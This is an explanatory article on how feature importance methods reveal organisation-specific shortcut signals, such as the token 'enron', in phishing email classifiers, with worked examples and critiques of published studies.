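# Using feature importance to find organisation-specific signals in a trained classifier

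## How a classifier comes to rely on an organisation's name

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into classes, such as phishing and safe emails or fake and real news articles. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled. If the examples of one class all come from a single organisation, the program can score well by recognising that organisation. Its score is then poor evidence of how well it will classify documents from other sources. Feature importance methods, which rank a model's inputs by how much they contribute to its predictions, can reveal the problem because the organisation's name often appears near the top.

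### Training and scoring a text classifier

A classifier's features are its measurable inputs. In text, a feature is usually a token (a word, a word pair or a piece of a word), and its value for a given email is the number of times the token occurs, or a weighted version of that count. Training looks for a way to combine the features that reproduces the labels. In the simplest models, each token has one weight. The model adds up the weights of the tokens in an email to get a score, and classifies the email as phishing if the score passes a threshold.

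A model can memorise its training examples, so developers test it on examples held out from training. Hamid, Jha and Rahimi (2026), in *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications*, held out a random fifth of their 82,078 emails (16,416) as a test set. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model labels correctly. With phishing as the positive class, precision is the share of flagged emails that are phishing, and recall is the share of phishing emails that the model flags. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), and is low if either is low.

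Which error matters more depends on the use. Cormack and Lynam, in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, point out that a legitimate message in the spam folder may be lost for good, while spam in the inbox is mostly an annoyance. A missed phishing email, however, can lead to a stolen password. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Two other measures don't require a fixed threshold. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random phishing email above a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each phishing email's position when all emails are ranked from highest score to lowest. A random ranking gets roughly the share of phishing in the data. Average precision is more informative than AUC when phishing is rare, because a filter can then have an excellent AUC even if most of the emails it flags are safe.

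### Why the label and the organisation coincide

Companies do not normally publish their email. Capturing everything that reaches a mailbox is easy, but getting permission to publish it from the owner and everyone who wrote to them is "nearly impossible", according to Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006). The main exception is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, whose email became public during a federal investigation. Researchers have drawn safe emails from that archive ever since, but they have to get phishing emails elsewhere. *MeAJOR Corpus* (2025), a survey and merger of email datasets, lists two popular collections that contain only malicious messages, the Nazario corpus and the Nigerian Fraud letters.

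The result can be a training set in which an email's source determines its label. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal, 2025) used 2,500 safe emails, all from Enron, and 2,500 phishing emails, all from Nazario. The phishing emails date from 2015 onwards, more than a decade after Enron's collapse, so an email's age also predicts its label. BERT, a language model from Google, reached 98.55% validation accuracy on this data. That accuracy may come from detecting phishing or from recognising old Enron emails, and no score computed on these 5,000 emails can distinguish the two.

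Mixing in more collections helps only partly. *PhishSigma++* (2026) draws on four sources, but only SpamAssassin, a public spam archive, supplies both classes, so the source alone reveals the label for 24,130 of its 29,142 emails. Two datasets have cleaner designs. Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* contains all 75,419 messages, good and bad, that reached one server over three months. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) contains synthetic emails, many written as matched pairs of one safe and one phishing email set in the same office scenario.

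Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, an audit of a news corpus whose real articles all came from Reuters, puts the problem formally. Write each document as a pair (s, c). The content c is whatever bears on the true label: in an email, the request for a password or the false claim about an account. The provenance signature s is everything in the text that the originating organisation determines, from its name to its formatting habits. With y for the label, the trouble is that

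I(s; y) in the corpus ≫ I(s; y) in use,

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. With two equally common classes, the label holds one bit of uncertainty. In Kuikel and colleagues' training set the source removes all of it. In the mail that a working filter receives, knowing which company an email came from removes much less.

Training only minimises error on the corpus, so a rule based on s does as well as one based on c wherever both reproduce the labels. Which one the model learns depends largely on which is easier to extract. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, adds that models tend to rely on the unintended cue when it is less noisy than the relevant ones. A company name has very little noise because it is one token, spelt the same way each time, whereas phishing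 intent can be worded in thousands of ways. Verma concludes that error on the benchmark is a biased estimate of error in use, and that neither a larger model nor a larger dataset removes the bias, so different data or a different test is needed.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains a filter on 1,000 safe emails, all from company A, and 1,000 phishing emails from a public archive. All the numbers in this example are invented. Company A's name occurs in 600 of the safe emails, mostly in signatures, and in 5 of the phishing emails. The odds of finding the name are 600 to 400 in safe mail and 5 to 995 in phishing, and the logarithm of the ratio between them is

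ln[(600/400) / (5/995)] = ln 298.5 ≈ 5.7.

The name is very strongly associated with safe emails. The rule "contains the name, so safe" applies to 605 emails and is right about 600 of them, or 99.2%.

The effect of such a token is easiest to see in a naive Bayes classifier, which treats every token as independent evidence. In the version that counts absent tokens as well as present ones, the name's presence multiplies the odds that an email is safe by 0.6/0.005, or 120, and its absence multiplies the odds of phishing by 0.995/0.4, or about 2.5. (The logarithms of these factors, 4.8 and 0.9, add up to the 5.7 above.) Other kinds of model would weight the token differently, but all would learn the same association from the data.

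The developer then tests the filter on a random fifth of the corpus. This test set holds about 200 safe emails, 120 of which contain the name, and 200 phishing emails, one of which does. The rule is right for 120 of those 121 emails, which is 99.2% again. Because the split is random, the test set has about the same proportions as the corpus, and all its safe emails also come from company A. Repeating the split or averaging over several splits doesn't help, because the corpus contains no safe emails from other companies and almost no phishing emails that name company A. Only those emails would distinguish "comes from company A" from "is safe".

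Company B then starts using the filter. Hardly any of B's legitimate mail mentions company A, so nearly every email misses the factor of 120 and instead has its odds of being phishing multiplied by 2.5. If an email's other words leave the odds even, the filter now gives odds of 2.5 to 1 that it is phishing. Staff at company B will see a stream of false alarms and might blame a badly set threshold.

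The opposite failure is harder to notice. Suppose a phishing email arrives with the subject "Company A payroll: confirm your account". Its other words favour phishing by 50 to 1, but the name favours safe by 120 to 1, so the email passes as safe at 2.4 to 1. An attacker can cause this without knowing anything about the filter. Posing as a trusted brand is an ordinary tactic, as Hamid and colleagues note, and Kuikel and colleagues define phishing itself as the impersonation of a trustworthy source. The name was rare in the training set's phishing emails only because their writers were not targeting company A. The filter is therefore unsafe even at company A, where the developer might have expected it to work best.

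The table shows how the simplest possible filter performs in each of the three settings. The filter labels an email safe if it contains the organisation's name and phishing if it does not.

| Setting (1,000 safe and 1,000 phishing emails in each) | Safe emails with the name | Phishing emails with the name | "Name, so safe" is right | Accuracy of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training corpus, or a random split of it | 600 | 5 | 99.2% | 79.8% |
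| Company B | 5 | 5 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Company A, under phishing that imitates it | 600 | 700 | 46.2% | 45.0% |

The presence of the name carries about 0.38 bits of information about the label in the first row and none in the second, which is a small example of Verma's inequality.

### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the general phenomenon its usual name, shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. As an example, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance once the positions changed,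 because it had learned where the shapes were and ignored what they looked like. A test set from the same distribution as the training data could not have revealed this, since position and shape would give the same answer for every picture.

Their paper also recounts a medical case similar to the email one. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, knowing the hospital was enough for a fairly good guess. Each hospital had patients with and without the disease, so a link between organisation and label can improve a model's predictions even when the two don't coincide completely.

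### Names, indirect markers and house style

An organisation-specific signal is any feature or pattern that marks an example as coming from one organisation. The easiest to recognise in a list of tokens is an explicit identifier, such as the organisation's name, abbreviation or web domain.

Recognising indirect identifiers takes some knowledge of the organisation. An employee's first name, the city of the head office or the name of an internal project can mark the source as reliably as the company's own name. In the phishing classifier described in *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP* (Chakravorty, Price and colleagues, 2026), the strongest signs of a safe email include "vince" and "houston" alongside "enron". A reader who had never heard of Enron might dismiss "houston" as an ordinary place name.

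House style is even harder to see because it is spread across many tokens. It consists of wording and formatting habits, such as how people sign off, how they write dates, whether they write "attached please find" or "see attached", and which legal notice they put at the end of each message. Each habit is weak evidence, and many of the words involved are too common to look suspicious, but together the habits can identify an organisation even after someone has deleted every name from the text.

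### When such a signal is spurious

A signal can identify an organisation without being a fault in the model. In the 2024 survey of shortcuts, a correlation is spurious when it links the target to a feature that is not relevant to the intended task, however strong the correlation is. It becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. The survey also distinguishes spurious correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds being photographed more often near water, from those introduced by sampling, as when only the waterbird pictures in a collection happen to carry a photographer's signature. The near-perfect link between company A and safe mail comes from sampling, because the developer created it by choosing where to collect the mail.

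But "relevant to the task" leaves room for judgement. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, read 65 papers closely in the first round of their analysis and found that researchers seldom use the statistical definition of a spurious correlation, which is one that is not causal. Researchers instead ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it generalises to unseen data, whether a person would use it, or whether it does harm. Generalisation is the most practical criterion for auditing a classifier. By that criterion, a spurious signal is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not expected to do so where the model will be used.

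By that definition, the same token can be spurious in one filter and legitimate in another. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes*, an early comparison of filters, combined the good mail of particular Enron users with fresh spam to imitate personal filters, each trained for one recipient. An Enron employee's personal filter could reasonably treat "enron" as a sign of good mail, at least against bulk spam from senders who didn't know where the recipient worked. The same token would be spurious in a filter sold to other companies.

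An audit therefore has to ask whether the model depends on organisation-specific signals and whether that dependence would harm it in use. Someone with the model and the data can investigate the first question by experiment. The second also requires outside facts, such as whose mail the filter will process and whom attackers are likely to imitate. A high importance score for company A's name is directly relevant only to the first question, and even then the model may have enough other evidence to do just as well without the name.

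## Reading the weights of a linear classifier: the Enron emails

A linear classifier is the easiest kind to audit because it has one weight per token, and anyone with the model can sort and read those weights. Chakravorty and colleagues did this with their phishing filter and found that "enron" ranked first among the tokens that mark an email as safe. They did not measure how much of the filter's accuracy came from that token.

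### From emails to a sorted list

The audit starts by turning each email into numbers. The usual method for text is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It multiplies a token's frequency in an email by a factor that is larger for rarer tokens:

TF-IDF(t, d) = TF(t, d) × log[N / (1 + n)]

TF(t, d) is the frequency of token t in email d, N is the number of emails in the training set, and n is the number of those emails that contain t. Chakravorty and colleagues trained on 43,178 emails. With natural logarithms, a token that occurs in 10,000 of them gets a factor of about 1.5 and a token that occurs in 100 gets about 6.1, so one use of the rarer token counts roughly four times as much. Most software then rescales each email's values so that their squares add up to 1, which stops long emails from having larger values than short ones. The factors should come from the training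 emails alone, or information about the test set leaks into the model.

The next step is to fit a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability:

P(phishing) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … 

Each x is the TF-IDF value of one token, each β is that token's coefficient, and β₀ is a constant. The sum z is the log-odds of phishing, log(P/(1 − P)). Each token adds βx to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^(βx). A positive coefficient moves the prediction towards phishing and a negative one moves it towards safe. A token that doesn't occur in the email has a value of zero and adds nothing.

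The auditor then sorts the coefficients from most negative to most positive and reads both ends of the list. In a phishing filter, the name of the company that supplied the safe emails will normally be at the negative end, so someone who reads only the positive end to learn what triggers the filter would miss it. The auditor also reads well past the first ten entries, because the names of the company's projects and staff may have weights closer to zero than the company's own name.

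### Regularisation and the scale of the features

With thousands of tokens, some will occur in only one class by accident. An unrestricted logistic regression can keep lowering its training error by giving such tokens ever larger weights. L2 regularisation prevents this by adding a penalty for large coefficients. Training then minimises

C × (total error on the training emails) + ½ × (sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out β₀),

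where the error on one email is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A smaller C means a stronger penalty and smaller coefficients. Chakravorty and colleagues used the default, C = 1. They credit the penalty with preventing overfitting, but it offers no protection against a company name. It discourages large weights whether or not the pattern behind them will hold elsewhere, and a name that occurs in thousands of safe emails and few phishing ones reduces the error by far more than its weight adds to the penalty.

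The penalty also makes raw coefficients hard to compare when features have different scales. Suppose one feature is the share of an email's words that express urgency, typically 0.02, and another is the number of exclamation marks, typically 2. To add 1 to the log-odds at these values, the share needs a coefficient of 50 and the count needs 0.5. The share looks a hundred times as important, although both have the same effect. Its squared coefficient is also 10,000 times as large, so the penalty shrinks it much more.

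The remedy is to standardise the features before training by subtracting each feature's training-set mean and dividing by its training-set standard deviation. Each coefficient then gives the change in log-odds when its feature increases by one standard deviation. Hamid and colleagues treat their standardised model as the main result for this reason. They point out that without regularisation, rescaling would leave the model's decisions unchanged. With an L2 penalty, rescaling changes which features the penalty affects most, so it changes the fitted model as well as the feature list.

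TF-IDF values are closer to a common scale, but tokens still differ in how often they occur. For example, suppose two invented tokens both have a coefficient of −5 and a value of 0.2 wherever they appear, but one occurs in 20% of emails and the other in 0.5%. Each lowers the log-odds of an email that contains it by 1. Their standard deviations are about 0.08 and 0.014, so their coefficients per standard deviation are −0.40 and −0.07. The raw coefficient is the better guide to a token's effect on one email's score, while the standardised coefficient also reflects how many emails contain the token.

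Subtracting the mean from TF-IDF features has a practical drawback, because nearly all the values are zero and would become nonzero. In Chakravorty and colleagues' data, 98.70% of the entries are zeros, which leaves an average of 65 tokens per email out of a vocabulary of 5,000. An auditor can instead multiply each raw coefficient by its feature's standard deviation after training. This puts the coefficients on a common scale, although it doesn't undo the unequal penalty during training. Chakravorty and colleagues report only raw coefficients, so their list ranks tokens by effect per unit of TF-IDF.

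### Enron's email as the standard "legitimate" mail

Eze and Shamir (2024), in *Analysis and prevention of AI-based phishing email attacks*, used the Enron archive of about 500,000 messages to represent "regular" email. A widely used version of the archive covers the mailboxes of only 150 people, according to EnronData's *CALO Enron Email Dataset*. That version has no attachments, and its curators deleted some messages at the request of affected employees. They also converted invalid addresses to the form user@enron.com wherever they could. A classifier that uses email headers could therefore learn the company's name partly from the converted addresses.

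Enron mail is easy to recognise even without such help. To study the detection of AI-generated phishing, Eze and Shamir trained classifiers to sort emails into four collections: Enron, phishing emails they had generated with AI, Nigerian fraud letters, and Ling-Spam, which mixes linguists' mail with spam. A naive Bayes classifier based on the emails' words was right 99.3% of the time. A second program ignored keywords and measured style, such as word length, punctuation and parts of speech, and still assigned 97% of the Enron emails to the right collection. These results mean that a filter trained with Enron as its safe class could use many features of wording and style to recognise the source.

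Chakravorty and colleagues got their Enron emails from *Phishing Email Curated Datasets*, a public release by Champa, Rabbi and Zibran. The same researchers describe the Enron file in *Curated Datasets and Feature Analysis for Phishing Email Detection with Machine Learning* (2024). It holds 15,791 legitimate emails and 13,976 that they label as phishing or scam. The file is dated 2006 and mixes the two classes, which suggests that it is a cleaned copy of Enron-Spam, the set of employees' mail and outside spam released with *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes*. If so, only the legitimate emails came from Enron.

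Champa and colleagues also ran a feature importance analysis on this file, but it could not have revealed the problem because they scored whole fields of the email instead of tokens. In their most accurate model for the Enron file, which was right 98.69% of the time, the body had an importance of 0.91 and the subject line 0.09. The importance of the word "enron" would be included in the body's score.

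### What Chakravorty and colleagues found

The study combined three datasets into a corpus of 53,973 messages. The researchers removed HTML, links, email addresses, digits and punctuation, converted the text to lower case, dropped common words such as "the", and reduced the remaining words to their base forms, so "attached" became "attach". They then kept the 5,000 most frequent words and word pairs, excluding any that occurred in only one message or in more than 95% of messages. They trained on 80% of the corpus and tested on the remaining 10,795 messages.

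Logistic regression reached 95.41% accuracy and an F1 of 94.33%, against 93.86% accuracy for naive Bayes. It raised 218 false alarms and missed 278 phishing messages. The researchers then published a selection of the largest coefficients at each end:

| Points to safe | Coefficient | Points to phishing | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| enron* | −5.42 | http | +7.12 |
| vince* | −4.87 | remove | +5.89 |
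| language | −4.23 | info | +4.56 |
| schedule | −3.95 | click | +4.21 |
| attach | −3.67 | med | +3.98 |
| houston* | −3.41 | site | +3.45 |
| meeting | −3.12 | medication | +3.12 |
| project | −2.98 | free | +2.89 |

The researchers added the asterisks to mark tokens that they trace to the Enron corpus. "Enron" is the company and "houston" is the Texas city where it was based. They don't identify "vince", but he is almost certainly Vince Kaminski, who ran Enron's research group. If the safe emails come from a handful of mailboxes and one of them is his, his name will be in a large share of those emails, which would explain why "vince" outweighs "houston".

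"Language" has no asterisk, although its weight is greater than that of "houston". It is a strange word to find among the strongest signs of ordinary office mail, and it may come from Ling-Spam. According to ACL Wiki's *Spam filtering datasets*, Ling-Spam's legitimate messages come from the Linguist list, a mailing list for linguists. Chakravorty and colleagues don't mention Ling-Spam, so this is a guess, but counting how often the word occurs in each of their three datasets would largely settle the question. If the guess is right, they missed a signal of the kind they were marking because "language" doesn't look like a name.

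At the phishing end of the list, "med" and "medication" suggest advertisements for pills, and "remove" is a word bulk mailers used when offering to take people off their mailing lists. Of the eight tokens, "click" is the closest to phishing in the strict sense, but advertisers use it too. So the filter may have learned to distinguish between correspondence from a few companies and mailing lists and the bulk spam of the 2000s, which is a different task from detecting a forged request for a password.

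### The effect on a single email

Because the model is a sum, the effect of these tokens on one email is simple to calculate. Suppose an email has a 90% probability of being phishing, and someone adds "enron" and "vince" to it, each with a TF-IDF value of 0.2. That value is an assumption, but a reasonable one. If an email has 65 tokens with equal values, and the squares of those values add up to 1, each value is about 0.12. A distinctive or repeated token would have a higher value.

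A probability of 90% corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The two tokens contribute

0.2 × (−5.42 − 4.87) = −2.06,

which leaves 0.14, or a probability of about 53%. Adding "houston" at the same value subtracts another 0.68. The log-odds are now −0.54 and the probability is about 37%, so a filter with a threshold of 50% delivers the email.

This calculation assumes that adding tokens leaves the existing values unchanged. If the software rescales each email so that its squared values add up to 1, new tokens make the existing values smaller. Three new tokens at 0.2 each shrink them by about 6%. With the model's constant β₀ set to zero, the final probability is then about 34% instead of 37%, and the version with two tokens gives 51% instead of 53%. The correction is small here and makes the filter slightly easier to fool.

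The same calculation in reverse shows what could happen at another company. If the filter gives a genuine Enron email a 10% probability of being phishing, removing the three tokens raises that probability to about 63%. An equivalent email from another company would contain that company's name instead of "enron", but the name is unlikely to be among the 5,000 tokens in the vocabulary, in which case the filter would ignore it.

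### Two oddities in the data

"Http" has the largest coefficient in the table even though the researchers removed links before training, probably because the Enron file puts spaces around punctuation. Champa, Rabbi and Zibran's *Why Phishing Emails Escape Detection* (2024) quotes emails from the file that contain strings such as "11 : 15 am" and "e - mail". A link in that style would begin "http : / /", so a search for an unbroken web address would miss it. The later step that strips punctuation would then leave "http" as an ordinary word. The researchers' pattern for email addresses also fails on spaced text because it requires text directly on both sides of the @ sign. Some occurrences of "enron" may therefore be the remains of addresses that the researchers meant to delete.

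If this explanation is correct, the +7.12 weight is of little use in practice. Chakravorty and colleagues put their model online as a web application that applies the same cleaning to every email a visitor submits. People write links without the extra spaces, so the cleaning step would delete the links, and the filter's strongest sign of phishing would hardly ever appear. "Http" would then also be a spurious signal, produced by one dataset's formatting, even though a link is plausible evidence of phishing and readers of the list would be unlikely to question it.

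The class counts are also inconsistent. The researchers say that their test set contains 4,407 legitimate and 6,388 phishing messages, but their table of correct and incorrect predictions reverses these counts, and the table is almost certainly right. For the Enron file, they give 13,976 legitimate and 15,791 phishing emails, the reverse of what Champa and colleagues report. They say their second dataset has 747 legitimate and 4,825 phishing emails, but those numbers match a public collection of mobile phone text messages in which 4,825 are legitimate and 747 are spam. The classes therefore appear to be reversed there too, and the messages are probably not emails.

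The mistake seems to affect only the description of the data. The published precision and recall match the values calculated from the table with phishing as the positive class. Of the 4,347 flagged messages, 4,129 are phishing (95.0%), and the filter catches 4,129 of the 4,407 phishing messages (93.7%). After the correction, phishing makes up 41% of the corpus instead of 59%, and Enron's 15,791 emails are just under half of the 31,938 safe messages. This partly explains why the company's name has such a large weight.

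### How much of the accuracy depends on these tokens

A linear model calculates its score directly from its coefficients, so this filter certainly uses "enron", "vince" and "houston". Each word lowers the phishing score of any email that contains it. It is much less clear whether the 95.41% depends on them.

Suppose that "enron" occurs in 3,000 of the safe test emails (the researchers don't give the real number). If 2,900 of those also contain enough words like "meeting" and "schedule" to be classified as safe without it, deleting the token would create at most 100 new false alarms and lower accuracy by less than one percentage point. If all 3,000 are short notes classified as safe only because of the name, deleting it would lower accuracy by almost 28 points. The coefficient could be −5.42 in both cases. Retraining makes the effect even harder to predict, because tokens that tend to occur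 together share weight, and when some are removed, their weight can shift to the others.

Chakravorty and colleagues list dataset bias among their limitations and recommend removing such vocabulary before training. However, they do not report training a model without the three tokens or testing one on another company's mail. To check how well the filter generalises, they tested it on three emails that they wrote themselves.

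One of the three emails is a note about a project meeting with an attached presentation, and the model gave it a 99.06% probability of being legitimate. This is mild evidence that the filter can pass office mail without the Enron names, but the note contains three of the other words from the safe end of the table. Another is a sales promotion, which the filter wrongly flagged as phishing. The third is a crude phishing email about a suspended account, which the model gave a 94.09% probability of being phishing. None of the three mentions Enron, Vince or Houston, so they can't show whether those words would make the filter pass a phishing email. On the assumptions used above, adding all three words to the suspended-account email would lower its phishing probability to about 51%. The researchers could have checked this quickly in their own web application.

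## Scoring tokens in models without readable weights

Many text classifiers have no single weight for each token. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which may use "enron" at several points or not at all. A neural network such as BERT processes the tokens together, so the effect of "enron" depends on the words around it. An auditor has to calculate a score for each token in these models, and the result can depend on the scoring method. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review that mentions "eastwood". For the same prediction by the same BERT model, one method gave the name the highest score in the review, two gave it the lowest, and a fourth put it in the middle.

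Impurity importance and permutation importance rank tokens over a whole dataset. Shapley values, LIME and the gradient methods produce attributions, which score the tokens in a single email, so the auditor has to combine attributions from many emails to get a global ranking.

### Impurity and gain in tree models

A decision tree classifies an email through a series of questions, such as whether it contains the company's name. Each question splits the training emails into two groups, and training picks questions that leave the groups as unmixed as possible. *Classification and Regression Trees*, the 1984 book by Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone, made this approach standard. A common measure of mixing is Gini impurity, which for two classes is

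G = 2p(1 − p),

where p is the share of phishing in the group. It is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 for a group with only one class. A token's importance is the total fall in impurity over all the splits that use it:

importance = Σ (n/N) × [G − (n₁/n)G₁ − (n₂/n)G₂]

Here N is the size of the training set, n is the number of emails that reach the split, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that go to each branch. A forest averages this total over its trees.

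In the invented corpus of 1,000 safe emails from company A and 1,000 phishing emails, splitting on the name produces a group of 605 emails with an impurity of 0.016 and a group of 1,395 with an impurity of 0.409. Their weighted average is 0.290, down from 0.5, so one split gives the name an importance of 0.21, which is 42% of all the impurity in the corpus.

Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its software usually reports gain, the reduction in training error from the splits that use a token. Both scores take almost no extra computation because they are already calculated during training. Neither has a sign, so the list mixes tokens that indicate the safe class with tokens that indicate phishing. To tell them apart, the auditor has to count how often each token occurs in each class.

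### Permutation importance

Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001) introduced a score that works for any classifier with a table of features. The auditor measures performance on a test set, shuffles one token's values among the emails, and measures again:

importance = s − (s₁ + … + s_K)/K,

where s is the original performance and s₁ to s_K are the results after K separate shuffles. The simple filter that labels an email safe if it contains company A's name is right 79.8% of the time on the invented corpus. After shuffling, the name is about equally common in both classes and accuracy falls to 50%, so the name's importance is about 30 percentage points.

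The method needs labelled emails but no access to the model's internals. The number of predictions it requires grows with the vocabulary. Shuffling each of the 5,000 tokens in Chakravorty and colleagues' filter ten times, on their 10,795 test emails, would take about 540 million predictions, which is feasible for a logistic regression but very slow for a large neural network.

A network that reads tokens in order also has no column of values to shuffle. The usual substitute is occlusion, which removes or blanks out one token in one email and records the change in the prediction.

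### Shapley values

Occlusion can miss tokens that duplicate each other. Suppose a model gives an email a 10% probability of being phishing if it contains "enron", "vince" or both, and 90% if it contains neither. If an email contains both words, removing either one leaves the probability at 10%, so occlusion scores each word at zero, although together they lower the probability by 80 percentage points.

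Shapley values avoid this by averaging over every order in which the tokens could be added. "Enron" lowers the probability by 80 points if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second, so its score is −40 points. "Vince" gets the same, and the two scores add up to the full −80. The general formula is

φ(t) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {t}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the email's tokens other than t, n is the number of tokens in the email, and v(S) is the model's output when only the tokens in S are visible. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the tokens in S come before t. Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a game among its players. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) applied it to classifiers under the name SHAP.

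An email with 65 tokens has 2⁶⁵, or about 37 billion billion, sets of visible tokens, so software has to approximate. Kuikel and colleagues drew random sets, replaced the other tokens with padding, and averaged the change in the model's output from revealing the token of interest. The SHAP library's PartitionExplainer instead arranges the tokens in a hierarchy and scores groups of them.

A linear model needs no approximation. If a hidden token takes its average value in the training data, x̄, then revealing it changes the log-odds by the same amount whichever other tokens are visible. Every term in the average is therefore equal, and

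φ = w(x − x̄).

The coefficient of "enron" in Chakravorty and colleagues' filter is −5.42. Assume that the word has a TF-IDF value of 0.2 where it occurs and a mean of 0.02, which would mean that it occurs in a tenth of the emails. An email that contains it gets

−5.42 × (0.2 − 0.02) = −0.98,

and an email without it gets

−5.42 × (0 − 0.02) = +0.11.

Nearly every email at another company would get that +0.11, which raises the odds of phishing by about 11% relative to the average training email. The sorted coefficients don't show this, because an absent token adds nothing to the sum. The +0.11 comes entirely from the comparison with the training data. The auditor can instead compare against a set of company B's emails, none of which mention Enron. The mean is then zero, so "enron" scores zero in emails that lack it and −1.08 in emails that contain it.

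Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, used SHAP to explain a phishing filter's mistakes. They trained Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, on Enron mail with added spam, the SpamAssassin archive and a set of recent phishing emails. The model classified a SearchSecurity newsletter as legitimate, although it is labelled as spam in the dataset. The terms "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the prediction towards legitimate and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". The researchers conclude that the model had learned to equate Enron's formal corporate style with legitimacy.

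The example only weakly supports that conclusion. The model also trained on SpamAssassin's legitimate mail, which includes newsletters and technical mailing lists, so the association could have come from there. Retraining without the Enron emails and scoring the same newsletter again would help settle this. The paper also describes positive SHAP values as pointing to spam in one passage and to legitimate mail in another. Readers of such a list can work out which meaning applies by first checking the sign on a token whose effect is obvious.

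### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. It fits a small linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one email. The software makes many copies of the email, removes or masks a random selection of tokens in each, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then chooses the values a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on that minimise

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − (a₀ + a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + …)]²

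The sum covers the altered copies. For a copy z, f(z) is the classifier's output, zⱼ is 1 if token j is present and 0 if it isn't, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. The fitted value aⱼ is token j's attribution. In the example with "enron" and "vince", weighting the four possible copies equally gives each word −40 points, the same as its Shapley value. In longer emails the two methods generally differ, because they weight the copies differently.

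### Gradient methods

A neural network represents each token as an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. The gradient measures how fast the model's output changes as each of those numbers changes. Calculating the gradient requires access to the network's internals, but *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that it takes little computation, because it uses the same standard backpropagation as training.

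The gradient norm combines a token's gradient values g₁, g₂, … into one number. The L2 version is

√(g₁² + g₂² + …),

and the L1 version adds up the absolute values. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) credits the method to Simonyan and colleagues (2013) and Li and colleagues (2016). A large norm means that the output is sensitive to the token, but it doesn't say in which direction.

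Gradient times input, which Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas used on text in 2015, multiplies each gradient value by the matching embedding value and adds the results:

g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + …

The score is signed, and for a linear model with TF-IDF features it equals wx, the amount the token adds to the log-odds.

Both scores can fail when the model is already certain. Suppose the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 1. At an input of 1 the gradient is zero, so both scores are zero, although the input produced the whole output. Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline b to the actual input x:

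(x − b) · (1/m) Σ ∇f(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1 to m.

In the example, the gradient is 2 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 1. Multiplying this average by the distance of 1 gives the full output. For text, the baseline is usually a list of zeros or the embedding of a blank such as BERT's mask token.

| Score | What it needs | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity or gain | Trained trees | Global ranking, no sign | Almost none |
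| Permutation | Predictions and labelled emails | Global ranking, in lost performance | One pass over the test set per token and shuffle |
| Shapley values | Predictions | Signed attribution | 2ⁿ predictions per email if exact, far fewer with sampling |
| LIME | Predictions | Signed attribution | One prediction per altered copy, often 1,000 or more |
| Gradient norm | Access to the network | Unsigned attribution | One forward and one backward pass per email |
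| Gradient times input | Access to the network | Signed attribution | One forward and one backward pass per email |
| Integrated gradients | Access to the network and a baseline | Signed attribution | Often 100 to 1,000 gradient calculations per email |

### From attributions to a global ranking

The usual way to turn attributions into a global ranking is to average their absolute values over all N documents:

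importance = (1/N) Σ |φᵢ|

Averaging a token's contribution over all documents gives rare tokens low ranks. A name that contributes 1.0 in 1% of documents and nothing elsewhere averages 0.01, so it ranks below a common word that contributes 0.05 in every document. With SHAP, the small scores for absence raise the name's average to about 0.02, which is still lower. The name of a staff member or internal project could therefore determine how every email containing it is classified, yet rank below the part of the list that people read.

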